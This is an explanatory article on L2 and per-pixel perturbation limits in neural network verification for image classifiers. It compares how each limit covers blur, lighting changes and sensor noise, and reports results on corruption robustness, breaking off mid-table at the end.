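# L2 perturbation limits in neural network verification, and how they relate to blur, lighting and perceptual similarity

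## What does a limit on total squared change allow?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a stated set. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "cat" or "lorry". The set is then usually one picture and every picture close to it, and the aim is to prove that the network assigns them all the same class. Many researchers define "close" by limiting the largest change to any single pixel value. Others limit the total squared change over the whole picture, which is called an L2 limit. The practitioner's guide *Threat Models in Neural Network Verification* describes the L2 limit as the better model for some physical changes, such as blur and lighting.

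Researchers care how close an altered image is to the original because of a weakness that two groups found independently in the early 2010s, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*. An alteration too slight for a viewer to notice can change the class that a great many trained networks predict. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

### Adversarial examples, threat models and proofs

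A neural network receives a colour picture as a list of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. An ordinary image file stores each as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers commonly divide these by 255 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1, as *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) does for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A picture of 32×32 pixels becomes a list of n = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and one of 224×224 pixels a list of 150,528. Neighbouring levels in the file are 1/255 apart on this scale, so small changes are often written as fractions with denominator 255.

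*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) defines this weakness formally. For a picture x that the classifier f labels correctly, an adversarial example is the nearest picture x′, with all values between 0 and 1, for which f(x′) differs from f(x). The difference δ = x′ − x is the perturbation. Many authors accept any such picture within a fixed distance of x, not only the nearest.

That fixed distance is the most common way to specify a threat model, the set of altered inputs against which a network has to be robust. If Δ(x) is this set for an input x, a network f is robust at x when f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in Δ(x). *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, adds the condition that every picture in Δ(x) should still have the original true label. Otherwise, a network could be right to change its answer.

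In security work, a threat model also covers what the attacker knows, which can range from all of the network's parameters to only its outputs. A proof doesn't depend on this. A statement proved for every picture in Δ(x) holds whether an attacker chose the picture or a worn sensor produced it. Serban and colleagues think the security case for tiny perturbations is overstated, since someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or remove it. They see small perturbations as a matter of robustness, meaning whether a system keeps working when its inputs change slightly.

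If a strong attack program finds no adversarial example for a picture, there may be none, or the program may have missed one. Many defences have looked robust until somebody wrote a better attack, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) lists a series of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls robustness "a negative goal", because a defence is effective only if no attack can get past it. A certificate meets that standard because it proves that the predicted class stays the same throughout the stated set. For randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the picture, the proof holds with a stated confidence.

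Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Attacks give an upper bound on it, as Croce and colleagues explain, and certificates give a lower bound. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, ran both on 200 small photographs. Their largest network classified 145 of them correctly under attack, and they proved robustness for 127. For the other 18, neither the attack nor the proof succeeded, so it is unknown whether the network is robust on them.

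Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable. A network that is confidently wrong about a picture can therefore have a valid certificate for its error. For this reason, papers report certified accuracy, which counts only the pictures that the network gets right and has a certificate for. The lack of a certificate doesn't show that a network is weak, because a network may be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. A simple linear classifier, by contrast, comes with exact certificates, but they may be too small to be useful.

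### Norm, energy and average change

Write the perturbation as δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ, one change for each value. Its energy is the sum of the squares, and its L2 norm is the square root of the energy:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

An L2 limit of ε allows every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, so the total squared change, or energy, is at most ε². A per-pixel limit of ε applies to the L∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, which is the size of the largest single change. It allows every perturbation with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, however many values change. According to Serban and colleagues, the paper that introduced the term "adversarial example" measured distance in L2.

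Dividing the energy ‖δ‖₂² by n gives the mean squared error (MSE), a common measure of how far a compressed or restored image departs from its original. For images of the same size, an L2 limit of ε is therefore equivalent to an MSE limit of ε²/n. It also limits the root-mean-square change, which is the square root of the MSE, to ε/√n. This is also the largest possible mean absolute change, reached only when every value changes by the same magnitude.

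With ε = 0.5 on a 32×32 colour picture, the squared changes can add up to at most 0.25. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values, this changes each by 0.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.009, or about 2.3 levels out of 255, which few people would notice. The same total also allows a single value to change by 0.5, half of the full range. This is always possible because every value between 0 and 1 is at least 0.5 from one end of that range. In general, k values can change by 0.5/√k each, so four values can change by 0.25 each, or a hundred by 0.05 (about 13 levels). Those hundred values can form a compact patch or be scattered across the picture.

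When the change is spread evenly, ε = 3 on a 224×224 colour picture allows less change per value than ε = 0.5 on a 32×32 one. The limit on total squared change is 36 times as large, but it covers 49 times as many values. Each value can change by 3/√150,528 ≈ 0.0077, about 2 levels out of 255. If the change is concentrated instead, nine values can go from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn three black pixels white.

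Doubling ε quadruples the total squared change allowed, so four times as many values can change by a given amount. If the change is spread evenly over all values, each can change by twice as much. One value can change across its full range at ε = 1, four can at ε = 2, and nine can at ε = 3.

Cohen and colleagues give similar examples for ε = 1, which allows a change of 255 levels in one pixel, 80 in each of ten, 25 in each of a hundred or 8 in each of a thousand. "Pixel" must mean a single colour value here, because if all three colours of a pixel change equally, each can change by only about 147 levels.

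### The ball and the box

For any perturbation,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

The left-hand inequality holds because the energy is the square of the largest change plus other nonnegative terms. The right-hand inequality holds because replacing every squared change with the largest one cannot decrease the sum, which becomes n · ‖δ‖∞². Taking the square root gives the bound. The left-hand inequality becomes an equality when only one value changes, and the right-hand one when every value changes by the same magnitude.

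For a picture with only two values, all pictures within L2 distance ε form a disc centred on the original, while a per-pixel limit of ε gives a square that just encloses the disc. The two shapes touch at four points, where only one value has changed. The corners of the square, where both values have changed by the full ε, are √2 times as far from the centre as the edge of the disc. With n values, the disc becomes the L2 ball, the set of all images within L2 distance ε of the given image, and the square becomes a box. The box's corners, as Chiu and colleagues note, lie at a distance of √n · ε from the centre. That is 55 times the radius of the ball for a 32×32 colour picture and 388 times for a 224×224 one.

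In high dimensions, much more of a box lies in its corners, outside the largest ball that fits inside it, than intuition from two or three dimensions suggests. A disc fills 79% of the square around it, and a sphere fills 52% of its cube. In 3,072 dimensions, the ball fills less than one part in 10^4,000 of its box.

A certificate for a per-pixel limit of ε also covers the L2 ball of radius ε, because no pixel in that ball changes by more than ε. But for an image with n pixel values, a certificate for an L2 ball of radius ε covers a per-pixel limit of only ε/√n.

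At the budgets used in practice, L2 and per-pixel limits often each allow changes that the other forbids. RobustBench tests small colour images under a per-pixel limit of 8/255 and, separately, under an L2 budget of 0.5. The L2 budget allows a single value to change by 127 levels, far more than the 8 allowed by the per-pixel limit. Changing all 3,072 values by 8 levels satisfies the per-pixel limit, but the L2 norm of that change is 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Within the L2 budget, at most 254 values could change by 8 levels.

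This is why, under a rule in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, an adversarial example that keeps every change below 0.1 does not refute a defence's claim of robustness to L2 perturbations of norm up to 1.5. On a 32×32 colour picture, such an example can have an L2 norm of up to 5.5. It may well show, though, that the defence is of little practical use.

### Budgets in common use

The usual test datasets are MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes), Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports certificates on all of these except MNIST. The last column below shows how much each value changes, in levels out of 255, if the full L2 limit is spread evenly over all values.

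| Images | Values (n) | L2 budget ε | Used by | Even change, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28×28 grey | 784 | 0.3; 1 | Chiu and colleagues | 2.7; 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 colour | 3,072 | 8/255; 24/255 | Chiu and colleagues | 0.14; 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 36/255; 72/255; 108/255 | Hu and colleagues | 0.65; 1.3; 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 0.5 | Croce and colleagues | 2.3 |
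| Tiny-ImageNet, 64×64 colour | 12,288 | 36/255; 72/255; 108/255 | Hu and colleagues | 0.32; 0.65; 0.97 |
| ImageNet, 224×224 colour | 150,528 | 36/255; 1 | Hu and colleagues | 0.09; 0.66 |
| ImageNet, 224×224 colour | 150,528 | 0.5; 1; 2; 3 | Cohen and colleagues | 0.33; 0.66; 1.3; 2.0 |

Per-pixel limits are more uniform. Croce and colleagues use 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the practitioner's guide lists 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255 as standard values.

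Some of the spread in the L2 column comes from habit. Hu and colleagues describe the customary ImageNet budget as 36/255 for networks built to have a known Lipschitz constant (a cap on how strongly the output can react to the input) and 1 for randomized smoothing. A budget of 1 allows about fifty times as much total squared change as 36/255, so the two are further apart than they look.

How much a fixed ε lets each pixel value change depends on the size of the image. Going from 56×56 to 224×224 pixels multiplies the number of values by 16, so a change spread evenly over the image can alter each value only a quarter as much. Cohen and colleagues raise this as a possible objection to their own results, since it makes a fixed radius "less impressive" on a larger image. They reply that larger images also tolerate more of the noise their method relies on, so the radius can grow with resolution.

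The notation "8/255" causes the most confusion because it is used for both norms. As a per-pixel limit on CIFAR-10, it lets all 3,072 values change by up to eight levels each. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that attacks at this setting are unrealistically strong, on the grounds that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. As an L2 limit, 8/255 allows one value to change by eight levels. If the altered picture must be an ordinary image file, in which values change only in whole levels, the L2 limit allows at most 64 values to change, by one level each, and at least 3,008 stay the same. The largest total squared change under the per-pixel limit is 3,072 times the largest under the L2 limit. Chiu and colleagues used the L2 limit when they certified the 127 pictures for their largest network.

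## Do blur and lighting changes fit an L2 limit better than a per-pixel limit?

The usual argument for an L2 limit is that it "allows larger perturbations to some pixels if others change less", as *Threat Models in Neural Network Verification* puts it. Blur seems to be a change of this kind, because it alters a picture mostly along its edges and leaves flat areas, such as a clear sky, almost as they were. But a single value that changes too much breaks a per-pixel limit, even if nothing else in the picture changes. The guide extends the argument to lighting, and its table of norms lists "global image changes, blur/lighting" among the typical uses of L2.

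Attack programs do use this freedom. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), a study of neural networks as models of the brain, ran the same attacks under both limits. The changes could appear to gather on the salient parts of an image under the L2 limit, but spread thinly over the whole image under the per-pixel limit. An attacker can choose where to put a change, however, while the pattern of a blur or a lighting change depends on the scene and the camera. The argument for an L2 limit holds only if those patterns leave most of the picture unchanged.

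Not everyone agrees that an L2 limit fits these changes better. In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) count lighting adjustments and colour shifts among the changes that cause large perturbations in any of the usual norms. They consider verifiers built for norm limits unable to handle such changes, so they certify a range of brightness or hue directly. Even the practitioner's guide, in its closing advice, recommends "physical or semantic threat models" for weather and lighting. Arithmetic explains most of this disagreement.

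### How to compare the two limits

Suppose a change has a fixed pattern and an adjustable strength, like a lamp on a dimmer. Doubling the strength doubles the L2 norm and also doubles the largest single change. Write ε₂ for the L2 limit and ε∞ for the per-pixel limit. The L2 limit then allows a stronger version of the change whenever

‖δ‖₂ / ‖δ‖∞ < ε₂ / ε∞

Squaring the left-hand side gives the energy divided by the square of the largest change, which is an effective count of changed values. If 500 values change by the same amount and the rest don't change, the count is 500. If some of the 500 change less than others, the count is lower. The L2 limit allows a larger change than the per-pixel limit when the effective count is below (ε₂/ε∞)², and a smaller one when it is above.

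The break-even point depends on the budgets. For ImageNet, *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar, 2020) studied networks trained against a per-pixel limit of 4/255 and a network trained against an L2 limit of 3. Those limits put the break-even point at about 36,600 values, or 24% of the values in a 224×224 colour picture. For CIFAR-10, the RobustBench budgets of 8/255 per pixel and 0.5 in L2 put it at 254 values, or 8% of those in a 32×32 colour picture.

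Nobody chose these pairs of budgets to be equivalent. Croce and colleagues took their thresholds from earlier work, which used the criterion that the true label should stay the same. If the ImageNet L2 budget is 1 instead of 3, the break-even point drops to about 4,100 values, and at 36/255 it drops to 81. Which limit allows more therefore depends on the pair of budgets being compared. The effective count depends only on the change, so it still shows which changes suit an L2 limit better than others.

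The calculations below ignore clipping. A white pixel can't get any brighter, for example, so real changes to pictures with many very bright or very dark areas are somewhat smaller than calculated.

### Blur across a single edge

Blurring replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, an operation called a convolution. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) describe the standard form in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*. A small grid of weights, the kernel, passes over each colour channel separately, and the weights add up to 1 so the picture keeps its overall brightness.

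The simplest example is a three-pixel horizontal box blur, which replaces each value with the average of itself and the values to its left and right. In a picture with one vertical edge, where every value is a on the left and a + c on the right, the blur changes only the two columns next to the edge, because everywhere else the three averaged values are equal. The last column before the edge becomes (a + a + (a + c))/3 = a + c/3, an increase of c/3. The first column after it becomes (a + (a + c) + (a + c))/3 = a + 2c/3, a decrease of c/3.

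In a 224×224 colour picture, those two columns hold 2 × 224 × 3 = 1,344 values. The energy is 1,344 × c²/9 ≈ 149c², and the L2 norm is its square root, about 12.2c. An L2 limit of 3 therefore allows the blur for edges with a contrast c of up to about 0.25, or 63 levels out of 255. The per-pixel limit of 4/255 requires c/3 ≤ 4/255, so it allows a contrast of only about 0.05, or 12 levels. The practitioners' argument is right in this case, because the L2 limit allows the blur at about five times the contrast.

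The L2 limit's advantage nearly disappears on a small picture. With 32 rows, the edge touches 192 values and the norm is about 4.6c. The L2 limit of 0.5 allows a contrast of up to 0.11, and the per-pixel limit of 8/255 allows 0.09. The advantage is smaller because one edge touches 6% of the values in the small picture, against 0.9% in the large one, and because the limits used for small pictures allow equal contrast at a lower share of changed values.

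The same calculation works for an outline of any shape, because each pixel of edge length changes about six values by c/3. If all edges have the same contrast, the L2 limit allows more than the per-pixel limit as long as their total length stays below about 6,100 pixels in the large picture and 42 pixels in the small one. A square object 11 pixels wide has an outline 44 pixels long, so on CIFAR-10 an ordinary object with a clear outline is enough to make the per-pixel limit allow more. The L2 limit is better suited to pictures with one strong edge and many weak ones, because the strongest edge alone determines whether the per-pixel limit holds.

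Neither kind of limit allows much blur of a crisp picture. Blurring an edge between pure black and pure white adds 2/3 to the squared L2 distance for each pixel of the edge's length. An L2 limit of 3 allows a squared distance of 9, which is enough to blur about 13 pixels of such an edge. An L2 limit of 0.5 doesn't allow even one, and neither per-pixel limit allows any.

Wider blurs change the picture more, though not in proportion to their width. Widening the box blur from three pixels to nine raises the L2 norm of the change for a full-height edge of contrast c from 12.2c to 22.3c, and the largest change to any pixel from c/3 to 4c/9. The L2 limit of 3 then allows contrast up to 0.13, and the per-pixel limit up to 0.035. Brückner and Lomuscio vary the strength of a blur with a parameter z, which runs from 0 for the original picture to 1 for the full blur, and the change grows in proportion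 to z. For a full-height black-and-white edge in the large picture, the L2 limit of 3 allows the three-pixel blur up to z ≈ 0.25, and the per-pixel limit up to z ≈ 0.05.

Brückner and Lomuscio object to per-pixel limits for a different reason, which is that they let every value change independently even though each value in a blurred picture depends on the values around it. That is true, but an L2 limit doesn't tie a value to its neighbours either. It only limits the combined size of the changes, so a larger change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others.

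### Which frequencies the energy comes from

One edge is a very plain picture. To work out the cost of blurring any picture, it helps to describe the picture as a sum of waves, from slow ones that drift across the whole frame to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The discrete Fourier transform finds the height of each wave. Parseval's theorem then states that the energy of a picture equals the sum of the energies of its waves. For one colour channel x with N pixels, and x̂ₖ for the transform at frequency k,

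Σ xₚ² = (1/N) Σ |x̂ₖ|²

Convolution is simple in this form because it multiplies each wave by a fixed factor hₖ. The change is the blurred picture minus the original, so wave k contributes (hₖ − 1)x̂ₖ to it. Applying Parseval's theorem to the change gives

‖δ‖₂² = (1/N) Σ |1 − hₖ|² |x̂ₖ|²

which is exact if the picture wraps round at its borders and close to exact otherwise. Where the blur leaves a wave alone, hₖ is 1 and the wave adds nothing to the energy. Where the blur wipes a wave out, hₖ is 0 and the wave adds all of its own energy. The L2 cost of a blur is therefore the energy of the detail it takes away, weighted by how thoroughly it does so.

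A three-pixel box blur multiplies the height of a wave that repeats every p pixels horizontally by h = (1 + 2 cos(2π/p))/3. A wave with a period of 32 pixels loses 1.3% of its height, one with a period of 8 loses 20%, one with a period of 4 loses two thirds, and one with a period of 3 disappears. The energy of the change is proportional to the square of the height lost, so for waves of the same height, the change has about 2,700 times as much energy at a period of 4 pixels as at a period of 32. The box kernel also has the unusual property of inverting the finest waves, which alternate every pixel, and shrinking them to a third of their height, so the change is larger than the original wave.

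Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, which correspond to gradual changes across the image. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured the average frequency content of the CIFAR-10 validation images and of the changes that various common corruptions make to them. Many of the blurs remove or alter high-frequency content, so the changes they make have more of their energy at high frequencies. Fog and contrast changes have their energy mainly at low frequencies, and Gaussian noise spreads it evenly across all frequencies. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) groups corruptions the same way, classing blur as high-frequency because it weakens edges, and fog, haze and contrast as low-frequency.

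Yin and colleagues measure this by filtering the change to keep only the fine waves, then dividing the remaining energy by the total. Their filter keeps a 27×27 block of the 32×32 frequencies in a CIFAR-10 picture. The result should therefore be about 71% for noise spread evenly across frequencies and exactly 0% for a uniform brightness shift, which has no waves.

Blur has a small L2 norm because it acts on the frequencies where a photograph has the least energy, while fog and brightness changes act on those where it has the most. That alone doesn't favour an L2 limit over a per-pixel one. Two changes with equal energy have equal L2 norms whatever their frequencies, but the largest change to any one pixel depends on how the waves line up. Waves of many frequencies line up in one place at an edge but not in a texture, so the change at an edge has a high peak in a few columns and a low effective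 count.

### Why texture removes the advantage

In a picture of vertical stripes one pixel wide, with contrast c between light and dark, the three-pixel average combines each value with two neighbours of the opposite shade. Every value changes by 2c/3, so the effective count is n, its maximum.

The norm for a 224×224 colour picture is (2c/3) × √150,528 ≈ 259c, about 21 times the norm for the single edge. An L2 limit of 3 allows stripes with a contrast of up to 0.012, or 3 levels, while the per-pixel limit of 4/255 allows up to 0.024, or 6 levels. On the 32×32 picture, the L2 limit allows up to 3.4 levels and the per-pixel limit up to 12.

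Real textures such as grass, gravel, fur or woven cloth are less regular than stripes, but blur also changes them almost everywhere. The L2 limit's advantage shrinks gradually as a picture gains edges. If full-height edges of equal contrast cross the large picture, the advantage disappears at about 27 edges, or one every eight pixels. A photograph of a boat on calm water is well below that density, while one of a gravel path may be above it. Whether an L2 limit suits blur better therefore depends partly on the picture.

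### Brightness, exposure and contrast

A uniform brightness shift adds the same amount b to every value, so its norm is b√n and its effective count is again n. On a 32×32 colour picture, the largest shift the per-pixel limit allows is 8/255, which has a norm of 1.74, far over the L2 budget. On the 224×224 picture, a shift of 4/255 has a norm of 6.1, about twice the L2 budget of 3. At both sizes, the per-pixel limit therefore allows a larger shift than the L2 limit for this most basic lighting change, contrary to the practitioners' claim.

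Most lighting changes scale the values instead of shifting them, because a stronger lamp adds more light to a pale surface than to a dark one. Mohapatra and colleagues write brightness and contrast adjustments in one formula, in which each value x becomes (1 + g)x + b, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Leaving out the clipping, each value changes by gx + b. If the picture's values have mean m and standard deviation s, the energy is

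‖δ‖₂² = n[(gm + b)² + g²s²]

The first term is the change in average brightness, and the second is the change in contrast.

For an exposure change, b is 0 and every value grows by the same percentage. The norm is then g√n × √(m² + s²). A picture with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has a root-mean-square value of 0.5, so the norm is 0.5g√n, or 27.7g for the small picture and 194g for the large one. The usual L2 budgets of 0.5 and 3 therefore allow exposure changes of about 1.8% and 1.5%, respectively. Darker pictures allow slightly larger changes.

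The smallest step on most camera dials, a third of a stop, changes the amount of light by 26%. Ordinary image files compress bright tones, so their pixel values change by about 11%, which is still six or seven times as much as these L2 limits allow.

In the large picture, the per-pixel limit allows practically the same exposure change as the L2 limit. If the picture contains some pure white, an exposure change of g changes the white pixels by g and all others by less, so the limit of 4/255 allows a change of 1.6%. In the small picture, the per-pixel limit of 8/255 allows 3.1%, compared with 1.8% for L2.

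Setting b to −gm changes only the contrast and keeps the average brightness fixed. The norm falls to gs√n. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the L2 limits allow contrast changes of 3.0% in the small picture and 2.6% in the large one. For a picture that contains both black and white, the per-pixel limits allow 5.2% and 2.6%. An L2 limit allows the largest contrast changes in low-contrast pictures, where most values lie near the mean and change little.

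### Highlights and shadows

Lighting can also change in only part of a picture, as when a reflection appears on a car bonnet or a lamp lights part of a wall. If a 10×10 patch of the large picture brightens by 0.15, or 38 levels, 300 values change and the L2 norm of the change is 0.15 × √300 ≈ 2.6. This is within the L2 limit of 3, but the change to each value is almost ten times the per-pixel limit of 4/255.

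The practitioners' argument applies here as they state it, and the effective count gives the patch size up to which it holds. The L2 limit allows a stronger uniform brightening or shadow than the per-pixel limit if the patch covers less than about a quarter of the large picture or a twelfth of the small one. In the small 32×32 picture, a 10×10 patch covers about a tenth of the area, slightly more than that threshold, so it can brighten by 7.4 levels under the L2 limit and by 8 under the per-pixel limit.

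However, the highlights that fit are small. The L2 limit of 3 allows a brightening of 0.15 over at most 133 pixels, or 0.3% of a 224×224 picture. A shadow of the same depth over a quarter of the picture has an L2 norm of 29, nearly ten times the limit. Such a shadow is close to the break-even point, but it far exceeds both limits.

### Sensor noise

A simple model of camera noise adds an independent random amount to each value in a picture, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. When a picture has thousands of values, the squares of these amounts average out, so the L2 norm of the noise is very close to σ√n, where n is the number of values. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, calculate that noise with σ = 0.05 has a norm of about 2.77 on a CIFAR-10 picture. The norm varies by only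 about 1% from one random draw to the next.

Noise covers the whole picture, as a brightness shift does, but it doesn't favour the per-pixel limit, because a few of the random draws are much larger than the rest. The largest of 3,072 Gaussian draws is typically about 3.7σ, and the largest of 150,528 is about 4.6σ. Even that largest change must stay within the per-pixel limit. In the large picture, the L2 limit of 3 allows noise with a σ of 2 levels, and the per-pixel limit of 4/255 allows 0.9 levels. In the small picture, the L2 limit allows 2.3 levels and the per-pixel limit allows 2.2.

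Uniform noise, where every amount between −t and t is equally likely, has no outliers, and the result reverses. Its norm is t√(n/3). Noise that just meets the per-pixel limit therefore has a norm of 1.0 in the small picture and 3.5 in the large one, and both exceed the L2 budget.

### The cases side by side

The table shows the largest change of each kind that the limits allow. The second column gives the L2 norm for the 224×224 picture. The exposure and contrast values are for the picture with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.3. The blur is the three-pixel box blur.

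| Change and its size | L2 norm, 224×224 | 224×224, L2 limit 3 | 224×224, per-pixel limit 4/255 | 32×32, L2 limit 0.5 | 32×32, per-pixel limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur across one full-height edge, contrast c | 12.2c | 0.25 | 0.047 | 0.11 | 0.094 |
| Blur of one-pixel stripes, contrast c | 259c | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.047 |
| Uniform brightness shift b | 388b | 0.0077 | 0.016 | 0.0090 | 0.031 |
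| Exposure change g | 194g | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| Contrast change g | 116g | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| Highlight h on a 10×10 patch | 17.3h | 0.17 | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| Gaussian noise σ | 388σ | 0.0077 | 0.0034 | 0.0090 | 0.0085 |

The answer depends on the type of blur or lighting change and on the size of the picture, though "global image changes" suit an L2 limit least. On large pictures, an L2 limit is clearly better for blur in scenes with few edges, for small highlights, and for Gaussian noise, where it is better by a factor of two. A per-pixel limit is better for uniform brightness shifts and for blur of fine texture, and the two are nearly even for exposure and contrast changes. On small pictures, the L2 limit has at most a slight advantage for any change in the table, and the per-pixel limit allows a brightness shift about three and a half times as large.

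### Ordinary corruptions lie outside both limits

Kireev and colleagues measured the average L2 distance between clean test pictures and their corrupted versions in CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of artificial corruption at five strengths each. From the mildest to the strongest setting, the average rises from 0.43 to 2.98 for defocus blur, from 2.40 to 4.97 for motion blur, from 2.19 to 5.34 for Gaussian noise, from 2.80 to 9.51 for contrast and from 2.26 to 12.95 for brightness. Only one of the 75 averages, the one for the mildest defocus blur, is below the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

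The per-pixel limit excludes nearly all of them too. If no value changes by more than 8/255, the L2 norm of the change can't exceed 1.74, and 69 of the 75 averages are above that. Because these are averages, a flat, featureless picture may stay within a limit that most others exceed. Still, for most of these corruptions it makes no difference which of the two limits a verifier uses. Experiments are needed to find out whether a network that resists small L2 changes also copes with corruptions far outside the limit.

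Raising ε until the L2 ball includes the blurs and lighting changes that matter also admits every other perturbation with the same L2 norm. A uniform brightness shift of b has the same L2 norm as changing a fraction b² of all values from 0 to 1. Including a shift of 0.15 on a 224×224 RGB image requires an ε of about 58, which also allows a 33×33 patch to change from black to white. The certificate would have to cover all such perturbations, even though one or two numbers can describe an exposure or contrast change.

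*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), a survey of research on adversarial examples, makes a similar objection under the heading "Why not to use L2". It argues that a distance should be smaller between two pictures of the same thing than between pictures of different things. Otherwise, it isn't safe to give every picture in the ball the original's label. L2 fails this test in an example with handwritten digits, where uniform noise that leaves a digit's class unchanged has a larger L2 norm than most of the changes shown that turn it into another digit. The L∞ norm passes the test, and the author recommends it for visual recognition but would like something better than norm balls.

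The example does favour L∞, since uniform noise is spread as evenly as noise can be. A per-pixel limit can't be raised freely either. At 0.15 it would allow the brightness shift without letting any black pixel turn white, but an object that differs from its background by less than 0.3 could vanish if the two each shifted halfway toward the other.

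## Does robustness to small L2 changes carry over to blurred and relit images?

If a blurred picture lies inside the certified L2 ball around the original, the certificate guarantees that the network gives both pictures the same label. If it lies outside, L2 robustness training may still help the network classify it, because that training changes which features the network relies on. Measuring the L2 distance between the two pictures is enough to check whether the certificate applies, but finding out whether the training helps outside the ball takes experiments.

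### Where corrupted pictures lie

Most experiments use CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. Both apply the same 15 corruptions: three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four blurs (defocus, glass, motion and zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). The corruptions don't change the correct labels.

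Certified radii on CIFAR-10 are about as small as the usual L2 budget of 0.5. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) reports an average radius of 0.461 for randomized smoothing on clean images, counting misclassified images as zero. Among the corruptions that Kireev and colleagues measured, only the mildest defocus blur is, on average, within that distance of the clean image, while fog starts at 2.81 and zoom blur at 3.04. A certificate for the clean image therefore almost never covers the corrupted one.

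There seem to be no published L2 distances for ImageNet-C. If its mildest brightness change altered each value as much as CIFAR-10-C's does, the L2 distance would be about 16. That is seven times the CIFAR-10-C distance, because a 224×224 image has 49 times as many values and L2 distance grows with the square root of that number. The largest L2 limit commonly used for ImageNet is 3.

A verifier can also centre the ball on the corrupted picture itself. That certificate doesn't link the corrupted picture to the clean one, but it does show how stable the prediction still is. Sun and colleagues computed average radii this way for networks trained with Gaussian noise:

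| Pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.600 |
| Noise, pixelation, JPEG | 0.435 | 0.385 |
| Blurs, elastic distortion | 0.353 | 0.228 |
| Brightness, contrast, fog, frost, snow | 0.301 | 0.155 |

The certified radius shrinks most for lighting and weather corruptions, by 35% on CIFAR-10 and 74% on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues don't think these corruptions are simply harder, because networks built for accuracy on corrupted images do consistently well on all three groups of corruptions. They also added single-frequency waves of equal L2 norm to clean images, and the radius shrank much more for low-frequency waves than for high-frequency ones.

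### Training against the worst small change

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network robust within a norm limit. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst picture within the budget instead:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

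Here y is the correct label. Finding the exact maximum is too slow, so the training program approximates it. It computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a step of length ε in that direction, δ = εg/‖g‖₂. It then updates θ using the altered picture. Under a per-pixel limit, the step changes every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. For larger ε, programs usually take several smaller steps.

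### Results by corruption

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues published the first detailed results in 2019, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They tested a CIFAR-10 network that other researchers had trained to resist changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. This network did better than an ordinary one on noise and many blurs, but worse on fog and contrast. Under the most severe contrast change, its accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network.

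Yin and colleagues found a similar split that year. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 72.7% to 82.1% on Gaussian blur and from 67.7% to 82.8% on shot noise. It lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 72.6% on fog, from 94.9% to 87.1% on brightness and from 82.3% to 77.0% on contrast. Accuracy on clean images also fell by nine points, and only the loss on fog is clearly larger than that.

In 2021, Kireev and colleagues separated the two effects by trying much smaller budgets. With an L2 budget of 0.1, clean accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.6%. The table gives their CIFAR-10-C accuracies, in percent, for ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier. The last column is for a network trained with Gaussian noise added to half of its images.

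| Corruption | Ordinary training | L2, ε = 0.1 | L2, ε = 0.5 | L2, ε = 1 | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 83.8 | 87.1 | 83.7 | 78.6 | 86.5 |
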